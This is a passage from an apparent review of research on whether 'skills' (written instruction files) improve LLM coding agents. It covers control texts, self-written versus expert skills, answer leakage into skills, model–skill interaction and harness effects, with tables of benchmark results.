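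An evaluator who wants a control that can't help the agent should take it from an unrelated activity, as Huang did with office supplies. Comparing the skill with general advice about the same activity tests whether the skill's specific rules add anything to that advice.

*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) tested this second question with a skill that is mostly a prompt to be methodical. The skill draws on the philosopher Karl Popper and tells a model to treat its program as a conjecture and try to refute it with severe tests. İşcan gave 164 programming problems to Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model, and counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts passed.

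| What the model received | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No skill | 34.8% |
| The full skill | 56.7% |
| The skill's headings, without the procedure under them | 56.7% |
| General programming advice of the same length as the skill | 54.3% |

The headings alone raised the score by about 22 points, as much as Popper's method did, and general advice raised it nearly as much. Someone who ran only the first two arms would have credited the gain to the method. İşcan concludes that the structure helped and the procedure added nothing measurable. The scoring may have exaggerated the benefit of structure, because a prompt that makes the eight attempts more varied can raise this score without improving a typical attempt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all four arms scored between 95.1% and 96.9%, which left too little room to detect an effect.

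İşcan also found that a language model judge gave 10 out of 20 points for substance to an answer that contained only the skill's labels. This is a reason to use a verifier instead, because with a judge like that, a skill could raise scores just by changing the vocabulary of the answers.

A closer control keeps the skill's subject the same and changes the quality of its advice. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to write pairs of skills with the same intended scope, one useful and one harmful. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23.0% of 30 tasks without skills, 40.0% with the useful ones and 20.0% with the harmful ones. Having a skill on the right subject can't explain the 20-point difference between the useful and harmful skills. But that difference includes the harm from bad advice as well as the benefit of good advice, so it would overstate how much good advice helps compared with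 a neutral text.

A skill made for somebody else can also serve as the control. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared skills based on a developer's own past sessions with skills based on another, randomly chosen developer's sessions, and with one generic skill based on everybody's sessions. The generic skill raised the task-completion score by 3.11 points over no skill (p = 0.003), and the personal skill raised it by 2.37 (p = 0.084). In direct comparisons, the personal skill did not differ significantly from either the generic one (p = 0.392) or the other developer's (p = 0.838). The results therefore give no sign that personalisation itself helped, but they also don't show that the generic skill was better or that personal skills don't work.

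### The same knowledge in a different form

If a skill helps because of its formatting, rewriting it in another format should change the result. Xu and Wu (2026) tested this on 30 SkillsBench tasks in *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents*. They rewrote the skills at three levels of detail, from general principles to a step-by-step checklist, and made a second version of the middle level that included a worked example. Each model attempted each task five times in every condition.

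| What the agent had | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| Original skill | 67.3% | 50.7% |
| General principles | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Procedure, no example | 61.3% | 44.0% |
| Procedure with one example | 62.0% | 45.3% |
| Checklist | 58.7% | 45.3% |

Every version of the skill raised the pass rate, by 26.7 to 36.0 points for GPT-5.5 and by 18.0 to 26.0 points for DeepSeek. The skill's format mattered far less. Replacing principles with a checklist raised the pass rate by 0.7 points for GPT-5.5 and lowered it by 6.7 for DeepSeek, while adding a worked example raised it by 0.7 and 1.3 points, respectively. All four differences could be due to chance. But with only 30 tasks, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 8 to 16 points, so a better format might still add a few points.

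Every skill version Xu and Wu tested contained relevant knowledge, so their results don't strictly rule out that any long text would have helped. But length alone is very unlikely to explain gains of this size, because irrelevant text lowered the average score by between zero and about 3.5 points in the web-development, data-science and *SkillCenter* studies.

The direction of those effects also matters for the rest of SkillsBench. For example, if irrelevant text would have lowered its agents' scores by 3 points, the content effect would be 16.6 + 3 = 19.6 points, more than the published uplift of 16.6. But nobody has measured the length effect on those tasks, and İşcan's results for a small model show that it isn't always negative.

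### One sentence in place of a skill

Replacing the skill with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Use test-driven development" (writing tests before the code), is easier than writing a good control skill. If the agent does as well with the sentence, it didn't need the rest of the skill for that task. This could happen when the model can already use the method and only needs a reminder. In ClawsBench, for instance, the prompt with general rules helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 as much as the skills did.

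Dan Luu (2026), in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, ran a large experiment of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, had to write Rust software for Zstd, a file compression format. Luu tested 26 prompt conditions, including one with no extra instruction, one with "Make no mistakes" and many that named a testing technique or library, plus four conditions that used skills. He ran each condition 80 times at each of two levels of reasoning effort and counted the runs that passed every hidden test.

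No condition did dramatically better than the others, and the condition with no extra instruction did well above average. The three public skills that Codex had recommended underperformed. A fourth skill, which Luu wrote to steer agents away from their usual bad habits in testing, did reasonably well.

Several of the single-sentence instructions can serve as controls for the skills. One public skill, from a collection with 250,000 stars on GitHub, recommended test-driven development. Agents did poorly both when they tried to follow that advice and when a single sentence asked for the technique, so the problem may have been the technique, or at least how agents apply it. Another skill covered property-based testing, which checks general rules against many generated inputs. At the higher level of effort, conditions related to this technique tended to do well, yet this skill was among those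 that underperformed, so its extra text may have got in the way.

Luu also observed that when a prompt named a technique, the agents often wrote the tests they would have written anyway, inside a different framework. When it named a formal method, which uses mathematical proof to check a program, they mostly proved properties that didn't matter. A one-sentence control therefore tests whether naming a technique is enough, which it may not be even if the technique is good. Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the ranking, and the main experiment covers only one model and one programming task.

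A one-sentence control does not account for the skill's length. If a 5,000-token skill beats it, the gain could still come from the skill's structure or from general advice, so an evaluator would need a longer control to find out.

### Which control for which claim

| Claim | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| Installing this skill improves this agent's results | The skill against no skill |
| The gain comes from the content of the skill | The skill against an unrelated text of the same length and format |
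| The skill's specific rules add to general advice | The skill against general advice on the same activity, at the same length |
| The agent needs the whole skill and not just a reminder | The skill against a one-sentence instruction |
| The skill has to fit this particular user or project | The skill against a similar one made for another user or project |
| A skill that made no difference really is of no use here | The skill against no skill, plus an arm on the same tasks with help that is known to work |

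A company deciding only whether to install a skill needs only the first row, because a gain is worth the same to it whether it comes from better structure or expert knowledge. It may also want to try the one-sentence control, which takes little effort to write and could save thousands of tokens per run. A researcher who claims that a skill taught the agent something needs at least the second row. The control text should also reach the model in the same way as the skill. If agents open the real skill in most runs and ignore the control, the comparison no longer holds context length constant.

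## Whether the gain comes from knowledge the model lacks

A skill can help even if it contains nothing new to the model. The Log-Pearson method in the flood task is standard hydrology, so it was very probably in the models' training data, yet they passed almost no runs without the skill. Other skills contain facts that can't have been in the training data, like the invented rules in the *SkillCenter* tests. This difference affects who deserves credit for the gain, because a reminder relies on an ability the model already had, while a missing fact or method has to come from the skill's author.

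### Letting the model write its own skill

One test is to compare skills written by the model with skills curated by experts. If an agent does as well with the model's skills, the expert wasn't needed. Li and colleagues added this test to SkillsBench for three agents. In the first session, each agent received the task and Anthropic's guide to writing skills, but not the curated skills, and had to write skills for that type of task without solving it. In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills and no access to the first session's reasoning.

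| Agent | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% (−8.1) | 61.2% (+18.2) |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% (−11.3) | 66.5% (+19.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% (−11.5) | 60.8% (+24.8) |

Each agent is missing three to eight of its 261 self-generated runs, but even if all the missing runs had passed, the scores would still be roughly 7 to 10 points below the baseline.

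These scores fell well below the baseline. A lack of expert knowledge alone would not explain the drop, because a skill that adds no knowledge should leave the score roughly where it was. Li and colleagues read the records of runs with especially large differences between arms and found several problems.

In 10 of 12 audited runs in Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent didn't list, open or mention the self-generated skills. With curated skills, Codex opened at least one in 259 of 261 runs and Gemini CLI in 236, so the self-generated skills may not have appeared in the list that the harness shows the model. Runs in which the agent ignored the skills provide no evidence about their quality. They also don't explain the 11-point drops, since an unopened skill should have almost no effect.

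Having an agent write skills first also interfered with solving the task. In Claude Code, the session for writing skills and the session for solving the task shared a single trial. On a task to convert a 3D model to another file format, the writing session used up the trial before the second agent had produced anything. The first agent had already made and checked a correct file, but left it in a temporary folder because its instructions forbade solving the task. Claude passed this task both without skills and with the curated ones.

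Some of the skills the model wrote were wrong. For a task about measuring vital signs by radar, its script had such loose plausibility limits that its own implausible output passed, and it lacked a cross-check that the curated skill included. For the task about 3D scans, the model's skill gave the measurements in millimetres and included a script with a 1,000-fold conversion. Both agents that used the script reported a mass that was wrong by three orders of magnitude. The curated skill warned against assuming millimetres, but this example is weaker evidence because somebody later patched the task's verifier to accept them.

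If the self-generated skills had matched the curated ones, that would have been good evidence that the models didn't need an expert. Their failure to do so is harder to interpret, because the models could have lacked knowledge, written it down badly or never seen the skill. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this arm of the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

### What disappears when a model rewrites a skill

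Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, gave a model an expert-written skill and a one-sentence description of its topic, and asked it to find problems and improve the skill. The model then kept revising its own version, for thirty rounds in total, without ever seeing a task or a test result. Any scripts that came with the skill stayed the same. Afterwards, the same model attempted tasks with the original and rewritten versions.

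Thirty rounds of rewriting the skills lowered the average pass rate on SkillsBench by 14.6 points across six models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. The first rewrite accounted for 7.1 points of that loss. All six models did worse, by 10.3 to 23.0 points. Scores also fell on LogicBench (logical reasoning) and MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations), where the skill was in the prompt, so the model couldn't overlook it. On LogicBench, the models did no better with the rewritten skills than with no skill. On MedCalc-Bench, they scored 78.7% with the rewritten skills and 81.1% with no skill.

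To find out what the rewriting had removed, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills of its own from the one-sentence topic. They split the expert's skill into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and blocks of code. GPT-5.6-Luna judged which items appeared in the model's own skills and which remained after the rewriting. After thirty rounds, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten of the model's own skills remained, compared with 23.1% of those that appeared in none. A second judge found a similar gap on 20 of the tasks.

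They then put lost items back to see whether the losses mattered:

| Version of the skill | SkillsBench | LogicBench | MedCalc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| With lost items that the model had written at least once | 30.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| With lost items that the model had never written | 34.5% | 80.4% | 83.1% |
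| With all lost items | 35.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

On SkillsBench, restoring the items that the model had never written recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points, twice as much as restoring the other lost items. The gap between the two scores, 34.5% and 30.1%, is 23 of 522 runs if each of the six agents ran each task once, which fits the percentages. Chance could explain part of that gap, but the other two benchmarks show the same pattern. The amount of text could also explain it, because rewriting removed more of the items that the model never writes, so restoring them may have added more text. But restoring everything added the most text and scored only about a point higher than restoring those items alone, which suggests that the choice of items mattered more.

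Guo and colleagues conclude that an expert's skill is valuable largely for what the model doesn't write on its own. The model may still know some of that material. Ten short guides show what a model tends to write about a topic, but they can't cover everything it could explain if asked. For example, a model might describe the Log-Pearson method well in answer to a direct question and still leave it out of a general guide to flood analysis. Questioning the models about each item would help to separate knowledge they lack from knowledge they have but don't use unprompted.

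Another of their experiments suggests that some of the benefit comes from getting the model to pay attention to the skill. They kept the content of the expert's skill unchanged, but tagged every item that the model had never written and added a note asking the agent to follow the tagged items exactly. The SkillsBench pass rate rose by 4.8 points on average, although these changes added no knowledge to the skill. GPT-5.6-Luna gained 12.6 points, while the other five models gained an average of 3.2. Because the comparison was with an untagged skill, it isn't clear whether tagging those particular items mattered or whether a firmer instruction to follow the skill would have had the same effect.

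Rewriting may do less harm when the model can test its changes. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B improve public skills without knowing which task the skills were for. For each skill, the model invented requests, ran an agent on them with and without the skill, and revised the skill after comparing the results. In six comparisons, one round of revision changed the pass rate by −1.0 to +4.9 points. But public skills may contain less expert detail than curated ones, so the revisions may have had less of it to remove.

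### Skills made from an agent's own attempts

Jiang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that skills mostly make an agent's work more consistent and rarely teach it anything. They had Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, attempt tasks from three benchmarks many times, and kept 88 on which it had both succeeded and failed. For each task, they put together six sets of five attempts, ranging from all successes to all failures. Codex then retried the task in three arms: with no help (the *raw* arm), with cleaned-up records of the five attempts (*workflow memory*), or with a skill distilled from those records.

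The agent succeeded in 61.9% of runs with the skill, 59.1% of raw runs and 55.9% of runs with workflow memory. The skill's 6.1-point advantage over workflow memory is unlikely to be due to chance (95% interval 0.8 to 11.4), but its 2.8-point advantage over raw runs could easily be (interval −2.3 to +8.0). That second interval is probably too narrow, because the raw arm seems to consist of 88 runs counted six times, once for each mixture.

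These figures use only one run per arm for each combination of task and mixture. The study's fuller results, with five runs each, show a larger benefit, averaging about 66% with skills and 55% without over the same tasks and mixtures.

A language model compared the runs and labelled how each skill had affected the agent. It labelled 65.7% of cases as the skill providing a usable procedure, such as an order of steps or a plan for checking the work, and 4.5% as the skill supplying concrete knowledge that the agent lacked. The remaining labels were for skills that warned about pitfalls, had no effect or did harm.

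One task is an example of steadying. The agent had to make an online shop's checkout respond within 800 milliseconds while still calling the external services it depended on. In the raw run, the checkout responded in 7 milliseconds and failed a test for code that skips those services. With workflow memory, it took 915 milliseconds because one request waited unnecessarily for another. The skill included advice to start each request as soon as the information it needs is ready. With that advice, the checkout took about 712 milliseconds and passed. The technique is common in web programming, so the model probably knew it already.

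The types of failure also fit this explanation. Software setup problems fell from 5.3% of runs without skills to 0.2% of runs with them, and output in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the underlying algorithm fell only from 8.3% to 7.4%.

The 4.5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the labels overlap. Instructions for the Log-Pearson method are both a usable procedure and domain knowledge, so a judge could reasonably give them either label. A person checked the study's categories of success and failure, but not these labels. The design also left little room for missing knowledge to matter, because the agent could already solve every task some of the time, and the skills could contain only what the models knew or had found out while working.

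However, what an agent learns while working can be valuable. Jiang and colleagues tested several kinds of help with Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI, on 26 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The success rate was 50.0% without help, 47.7% with a short plan based only on the task's instructions, and 79.2% with a skill distilled from five successful attempts. Both the plan and the skill described a procedure, so the useful part of the skill must have come from the earlier attempts.

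Skills based only on failed attempts did not help. On the SkillsBench tasks in the study, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 50.8% of runs without skills, 72.5% with skills based on successes and 45.0% with skills based on failures. Skills also worked better when the model writing them knew which attempts had succeeded. When Gemini's skills were based on three successes and two failures on Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate was 74.6% if the attempts were labelled and 40.0% if they weren't. The labels came from the verifier, so part of the skills' value came from information that neither the model nor an expert had supplied.

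In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such lessons carry over to new tasks. Agents practised on half of the tasks in each of five domains, including spreadsheets, software engineering and web search. A model then turned the records of this practice into a skill. The agents attempted the other half with the skill in their prompt, so they couldn't overlook it. Because the skill was written beforehand, writing it took no time away from these tasks.

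The study covered 150 combinations of agent, skill-writing model and domain. Scores rose in 75% of them and fell in 25%, with an average gain of about 2.3 points. On simulated household tasks, scores fell in 47% of combinations, compared with 13% for spreadsheets and software engineering. In the 25 combinations where a model wrote a skill for itself, the average gain was about 2.4 points.

The spreadsheet results show that a skill can help a lot without bringing in outside knowledge. GPT-5.4 gained 4.3 points from a skill it had written from its own practice runs, and 14.7 points from one that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had written from the same runs. Without skills, Flash-Lite passed 25.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 37.2%, so Flash-Lite probably had little spreadsheet knowledge that GPT-5.4 lacked. More likely, its skill contained more useful lessons from the runs or explained them better.

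### Whether the studies conflict

Guo et al. and Jiang et al. studied skills with different origins, and their results are compatible. An expert can add facts and methods that the model would not have come up with. A skill based on the agent's own attempts can't add much outside knowledge, but it can save the agent from having to rediscover what worked. In both cases, the skill contains something the model would not have written from the task description alone.

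| Who wrote the skill or plan | What the writer could draw on | Change from no help |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, for three SkillsBench agents | Professional experience | +18.2 to +24.8 points |
| A model, for the same agents | Its training and the task's files | −8.1 to −11.5 points |
| A short plan for Gemini, in Jiang and colleagues' test | The task's instructions | −2.3 points |
| A model, for Gemini on the same tasks | Five successful attempts at the same task | +29.2 points |
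| Various models, in Huang and colleagues' study | Practice on other tasks in the domain | +2.3 points on average |

The rows come from different tasks and agents, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable. But the texts written without input from an expert or earlier attempts didn't help. Huang's single-author study of model-written data-science skills also found no benefit.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper means by "procedure". Jiang and colleagues count a sequence of steps as steadying the agent, even if the agent would never have thought of that sequence. Guo and colleagues count both steps and facts as the expert's contribution if the model doesn't write them unprompted. Both could therefore be right about the same skill under their own labels. A direct comparison would require questioning the model to find out what it already knows, then testing the same agents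 on the same tasks with an expert's skill and with one based on earlier attempts.

### Know-how or the answer

Another problem with the 29.2-point gain from successful attempts is that the agent was repeating a task it had already solved five times, using a skill that summarized how it had done so. Jiang and colleagues instructed the skill-writing model to leave out task-specific data and file paths, but instructions for one task can still be close to a solution. The gains were much smaller in Huang and colleagues' study, where the test tasks were new.

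The self-generated arm of SkillsBench includes a clear case of leakage. On a task about stopping a web page from shifting as it loads, Claude passed every run with its self-generated skills and none with the curated one. In the writing session, it had inspected the website and listed the faulty components, the identifiers that the verifier would check and the order in which to make the repairs. The curated skill had only general guidance and measuring tools. (Liu and colleagues left this task out of their own study because of known faults in its environment or verifier.)

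SkillsBench has rules to keep its curated skills from giving away the answers to test tasks. A skill must be useful for a whole class of tasks, and it must not contain the test task's filenames, constants or identifiers, the exact commands that solve it, or its expected outputs. An AI agent checks each submission for leaks, and human reviewers then assess whether the skill would be useful elsewhere. These checks should catch a skill that contains the answer, but they can't easily catch one that fits the test unusually well.

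Li and colleagues' analysis suggests that a close fit between the skills and the verifier contributed to the largest gains. They studied the ten tasks on which skills helped most and looked for features of the skills that others could copy. These included stating the exact file format that the verifier inspects and pointing out a property of the correct result that it tests. They advise skill authors to concentrate on such details when an agent couldn't work them out alone. This is good advice for a user with a strict file format, and the gain is real, but it shows that the agent has learned the requirements of the job, not that it has become better at the subject.

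Liu and colleagues argue that the SkillsBench skills are tailored so closely to their tasks that they overfit. For example, the flood task came with three skills: one on downloading water levels from the US Geological Survey, one with the web address of the official flood thresholds, and one with code for counting the days a river flooded. Together, they say, these skills "almost directly spell out the exact solution guide".

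Their description doesn't match the one by Li and colleagues, in which the skill taught the Log-Pearson method. Looking up official thresholds and calculating a return period are different ways to decide what counts as a flood, so the two papers may describe different versions of the task. Until this is resolved, it is risky to use the flood result as proof that models lack a particular piece of hydrology, because the decisive help could have been the statistical method, the location of the data or the code.

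Neither side's evidence settles the dispute. The SkillsBench rules and checks make it unlikely that the skills contained the list of flooded stations, and 17 of 54 runs failed even with the skills. Liu and colleagues' example shows that the skills covered the main steps, but an agent still had to download the data, combine the steps and produce the result. They also found that Claude gained far less when it could find only public skills. This could be because the curated skills were overfitted, but it could also be because they were better or because Claude rarely opened the public ones.

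A fairer test would keep the skill fixed and change the task. An evaluator could ask about other rivers, another period or a different output format, and compare the uplift with the original task's. If the uplift stayed about the same, the skill would contain reusable know-how, and if it disappeared, the skill would be closer to an answer key. Most skills would probably fall in between.

### Instructions for a company's own products

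Software documentation is likely to contain knowledge that a model lacks. A model can't have learned about a product released after its training data ended, and it may have seen few examples of a specialised one. *Evaluating AI Agent Skill Performance with NVIDIA SkillEvaluator* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports results for more than 300 skills that explain how to use over 30 NVIDIA products. NVIDIA was evaluating its own skills. Agents in Claude Code and Codex attempted each test case with and without the relevant skill.

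| What the score covers | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer | 46 | 87 |
| Reaching the user's goal by the expected workflow | 39 | 78 |
| Loading the right skill only when relevant | 42 | 82 |
| Avoiding wasted steps | 43 | 78 |
| Security | 97 | 98 |

The scores are averages out of 100, from a snapshot dated 12 August 2026. NVIDIA acknowledges that the scores for loading the right skill and avoiding wasted steps depend partly on how the agent used the skill, which puts agents without it at a disadvantage. It considers correctness and reaching the goal fair comparisons, but the score for reaching the goal also depends on following the expected workflow. Correctness is therefore the fairest measure, and it rose by 41 points with the skill.

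That gain is much larger than the SkillsBench average, as one might expect if the models didn't know the products. The average improvement per product ranged from about 2 to 46 points, so some skills may have repeated what the models already knew. The test cases probably also increased the gain. NVIDIA's tool can generate them from the skill, for a person to review, so they may focus on what the skill covers. Agents attempted each case only once for 85% of the skills, and NVIDIA reports no confidence intervals.

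*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, also from NVIDIA, found a much smaller gain, 14.3 points in accuracy, though its agents started from a higher baseline. It also reports that the benefit of skills can shrink as models improve, even while total scores rise. Newer models may have learned more about the products, or they may just have less room to improve.

Neither publication compares the skills with ordinary product documentation. If agents did as well with the manual as with the skill, the gain would come from information that NVIDIA had already published. Any further gain with the skill would come from how its writers chose and organised that information.

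## Why the same skill helps one agent and not another

A model has to follow a skill's instructions to benefit from them, and some models do this better than others. Huang and colleagues gave one spreadsheet skill to six models. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 1.8 points and Qwen3.5-35B's by 9.5. Another skill, based on a weaker model's practice runs, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. The gain therefore depends partly on the pairing of model and skill, which makes it hard to say how much credit the skill's author deserves.

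### What the model has to supply

Skill authors leave out steps that they expect a competent reader to fill in. One skill in Yang and colleagues' October 2026 study of seven models described four functions for making and saving plans, but the test environment had none of them, either as tools or as installed software. The small model Gemma-4-E4B treated the functions as real, worked out a plan by hand, said it was ready to save and never wrote the file. Stronger models did better on this task with the same skill.

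In another case, a skill for recalculating a spreadsheet used the command "python", which didn't work on the test machine. Qwen3.6-flash got an error message and stopped, failing three of six tests. It passed all six with a version of the skill that suggested trying "python3" and added a final check of the results.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, suggest that strong models often supply such missing steps without being told. To find the steps, they convert the records of a strong and a weak agent into two lists, with each step labelled by its role, such as preparation, main action or check. They then calculate the cheapest way to turn one list into the other, and divide that cost by the total number of steps:

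distance = cost of the changes / (steps in list 1 + steps in list 2)

In one example, two five-step runs differ by changes totaling 4.0, so the distance is 4.0/10 = 0.40. Another model then edits the skill to spell out what the weak agent missed. The edited skills raised the weak agents' pass rates, but they also helped the strong agent, so some of the improvement must have come from making the skill better in general, not just from fitting it to a weaker model.

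Models can differ in how much they gain even when they start from similar scores. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave several models written plans for simulated customer-service tasks. As a control, they gave the models shuffled words from the shop's policy, matched to the plans in length. The real plans raised the success rate by an average of 7.2 points more than the control (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). DeepSeek Flash and Qwen gained the most. Kimi gained almost nothing despite a similar baseline, so a lack of room to improve can't explain its result. The estimates for individual models are imprecise, though, because the whole comparison used only 265 matched pairs.

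### Why there is no single correct split

A simple way to describe the effects of a model and a skill is

score = starting score + model effect + skill effect + interaction

Two models from SkillsBench, both in OpenHands, provide an example:

| | Without skills | With skills | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 34.9% | +16.8 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | +25.7 points |
| Difference between models | 14.6 points | 23.5 points | |

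Starting from MiniMax without skills, GLM's score with skills breaks down as

58.4 = 18.1 + 14.6 + 16.8 + 8.9

Changing the model alone adds 14.6 points, and adding skills alone adds 16.8. Doing both adds 8.9 points more than the sum of the two. The skills are worth 25.7 points and the better model 14.6 if those extra points are credited to the skills, or 16.8 and 23.5 if they are credited to the model. Which division is right can't be determined from the four scores. Shapley values would split the 8.9 points equally, but only by convention.

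The more a gain depends on the interaction between a model and a skill, the harder it is to divide the credit between them. In an invented example, a weak and a strong model both fail every run without a certain skill. With it, the weak model still fails every run and the strong one passes 80%. Neither the skill nor the stronger model raises the pass rate on its own, so the whole 80-point gain is interaction. The skill's author could reasonably claim all of it because the strong model fails without the skill, but so could the strong model's developer, because the skill doesn't help the weak model.

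How much a skill's benefit differs between agents also depends on how testers score the work. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists requirements for each of 842 tasks and scores the results in two ways. The strict score counts a task only if the agent meets every requirement, while the loose score is the share of requirements it meets. With strict scoring, skills added 19.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but with loose scoring, every model gained between 5.1 and 7.4 points.

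Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. Suppose each task has ten independent requirements, and a skill raises the chance of meeting each one by 7 points, from 70% to 77% for a weak model and from 85% to 92% for a strong one. The chance of meeting all ten is the tenth power of these figures, so it rises from 2.8% to 7.3% for the weak model and from 19.7% to 43.4% for the strong one. The strong model gains about five times as much on the strict score, although the skill helped both equally with each requirement. Real requirements are not independent, so this example is only a rough approximation, but it shows that a large interaction on a strict score need not mean that one model is better at using skills.

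The loose score is a better test of whether the skill changed the two models' behaviour by similar amounts, but the strict score is still more useful to someone who needs the whole job done.

### Whether stronger models gain more

Yang and colleagues report one of the largest differences between strong and weak models. They took 607 tasks with human-written skills from three benchmarks, including all 87 from SkillsBench, and put each skill directly into the model's context. They grouped the models by their scores without skills:

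| Group | Models | Average gain on 103 selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | GPT-5.6-luna, Claude Opus 5 | +29.2 points |
| Moderate | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not given separately |
| Weak | Qwen3.6-flash, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points |

The selection rule explains much of this contrast. Yang and colleagues kept a pair of task and skill if the frontier models gained at least 10 points from the skill, and at least 10 points more than the weak models did. If the frontier models already scored 95% or more without the skill, the moderate models had to meet this condition instead. They also dropped pairs on which the weak models did well with the skill. Across all 607 tasks, the gains were small and showed no clear pattern across the groups of models. The 103 selected pairs are useful for studying why weak models fail to benefit from some skills, but they can't show how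 often this happens or how large the difference usually is.

Selecting tasks by their results can also make chance look like an effect, because each model attempted each task only once in each condition. Suppose skills do nothing and every run has a 50% chance of passing. A tester runs a strong model and a weak model with and without skills, then keeps only the tasks on which the strong model gained and the weak one gained less. On those tasks, the strong model gains 100 percentage points and the weak model loses an average of 33.

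A later rerun suggests that chance affected the result for Gemma, the weakest model. Gemma first scored 2.9% with the original skills, 8.8 points below its score without them. When Yang and colleagues ran it again with the same skills, it scored 10.4%, which would eliminate most of the apparent harm. The other two weak models changed by less than one point. Using the reruns, the weak group's average gain would be about 3 points instead of 1.2, still far below the frontier models' 29.2. However, the researchers report no rerun of the frontier models, whose gain would probably shrink too.

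The study also has evidence on how weak models fail. In 86% of their failed runs with skills, they broke a requirement that the skill had stated. This doesn't mean that they usually read the requirement and ignored it. When the researchers labelled the first visible failure in each run, they assigned 131 labels across the 103 pairs:

- 51 were for producing no result, often after one or two tool calls or an unresolved error.
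- 35 were for producing a result that missed requirements stated in the skill.
- 28 were for losing track of the task, for example by working on the skill's own examples.
- 17 were for a complete but wrong result that the agent had not properly checked.

An agent that gives up after two tool calls will also break most of the skill's requirements, so the 86% probably includes several kinds of failure. The study gives no comparable figure for strong models, whose failed runs might also break stated requirements.

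If the wording of a skill is part of the problem, rewriting it should help. Yang and colleagues turned the four kinds of failure into a guide for rewriting skills and gave it to a strong model, Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3's rewrites raised the weak models' average score from 29.4% to 38.7%. Gemma gained the most, 14.1 points, but only 6.6 points compared with its rerun. The guide came from failures on the same 103 pairs, so it may work less well on new tasks. When the weak models used the guide to rewrite their own skills without feedback, their average fell to 27.1%.

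Other studies suggest that weaker models gain more. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), the source of 334 of Yang and colleagues' tasks, found larger relative gains for smaller models. Claude Haiku and Sonnet gained more than the Opus models, and GPT-5.4 nano gained more than GPT-5.4. But Nemotron models barely benefited, and Kimi K2.6 gained only 7.1 points, compared with 20.6 in SkillsBench. Most of the improvement was in a score for how well agents followed the skill's instructions, which favours agents that have the skill.

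*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, lists several studies in which weaker models had larger relative gains from skills. It treats this pattern as a hypothesis because the studies used different harnesses and definitions of gain. It also describes a case in which skills made an agent more likely to succeed at least once in four attempts but lowered its average score.

Across the 15 models SkillsBench tested in OpenHands, the correlation between a model's baseline score and its gain from skills was about −0.1, so neither weaker nor stronger models consistently gained more. The four models that gained most, by 20.6 to 25.7 points, had baselines between 27% and 33%. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained 4.1 points, and three of the four strongest gained between 7 and 11. Perhaps weak models can't follow the skills and strong ones need them less, but 15 models are too few to establish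 this.

Task difficulty also matters. In *SKILLS* (2026), a study of telecommunications work, GLM-5 Turbo had a high baseline of 73.0% and gained only 5.4 points overall, but it gained 33 points on the complex scenarios. In one area where it already scored 100%, a skill lowered its score by 25 points. Averaging over easy and hard tasks can therefore make a strong model look bad at using skills when it didn't need them for most tasks.

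### The same model in two harnesses

The harness affects how a model finds a skill, reads it and acts on it. SkillsBench tested three models both in their developers' own harnesses and in OpenHands:

| Model and harness | Without skills | With skills | Uplift (points) | Runs that opened a task's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | +18.2 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | +11.1 | 74% |
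| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | +19.7 | 99% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | +15.8 | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | +24.8 | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | +19.0 | 54% |

Opus had nearly the same baseline in both harnesses, but with skills it scored 8.1 points higher in Claude Code than in OpenHands. It opened the skills slightly less often in Claude Code, so the advantage didn't come from finding them more reliably. It may have come from doing more work, since adding skills raised Opus's token use from about 4.3 million to 6.4 million per run in Claude Code but lowered it in OpenHands. Gemini, by contrast, opened skills far more often in its own harness, which may explain part of its larger gain.

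All three models gained more from skills in their developers' harnesses, although GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher overall in OpenHands. These differences are uncertain because each pass rate has a margin of error of about 6 points by Li and colleagues' method, and a difference between two uplifts combines four pass rates.

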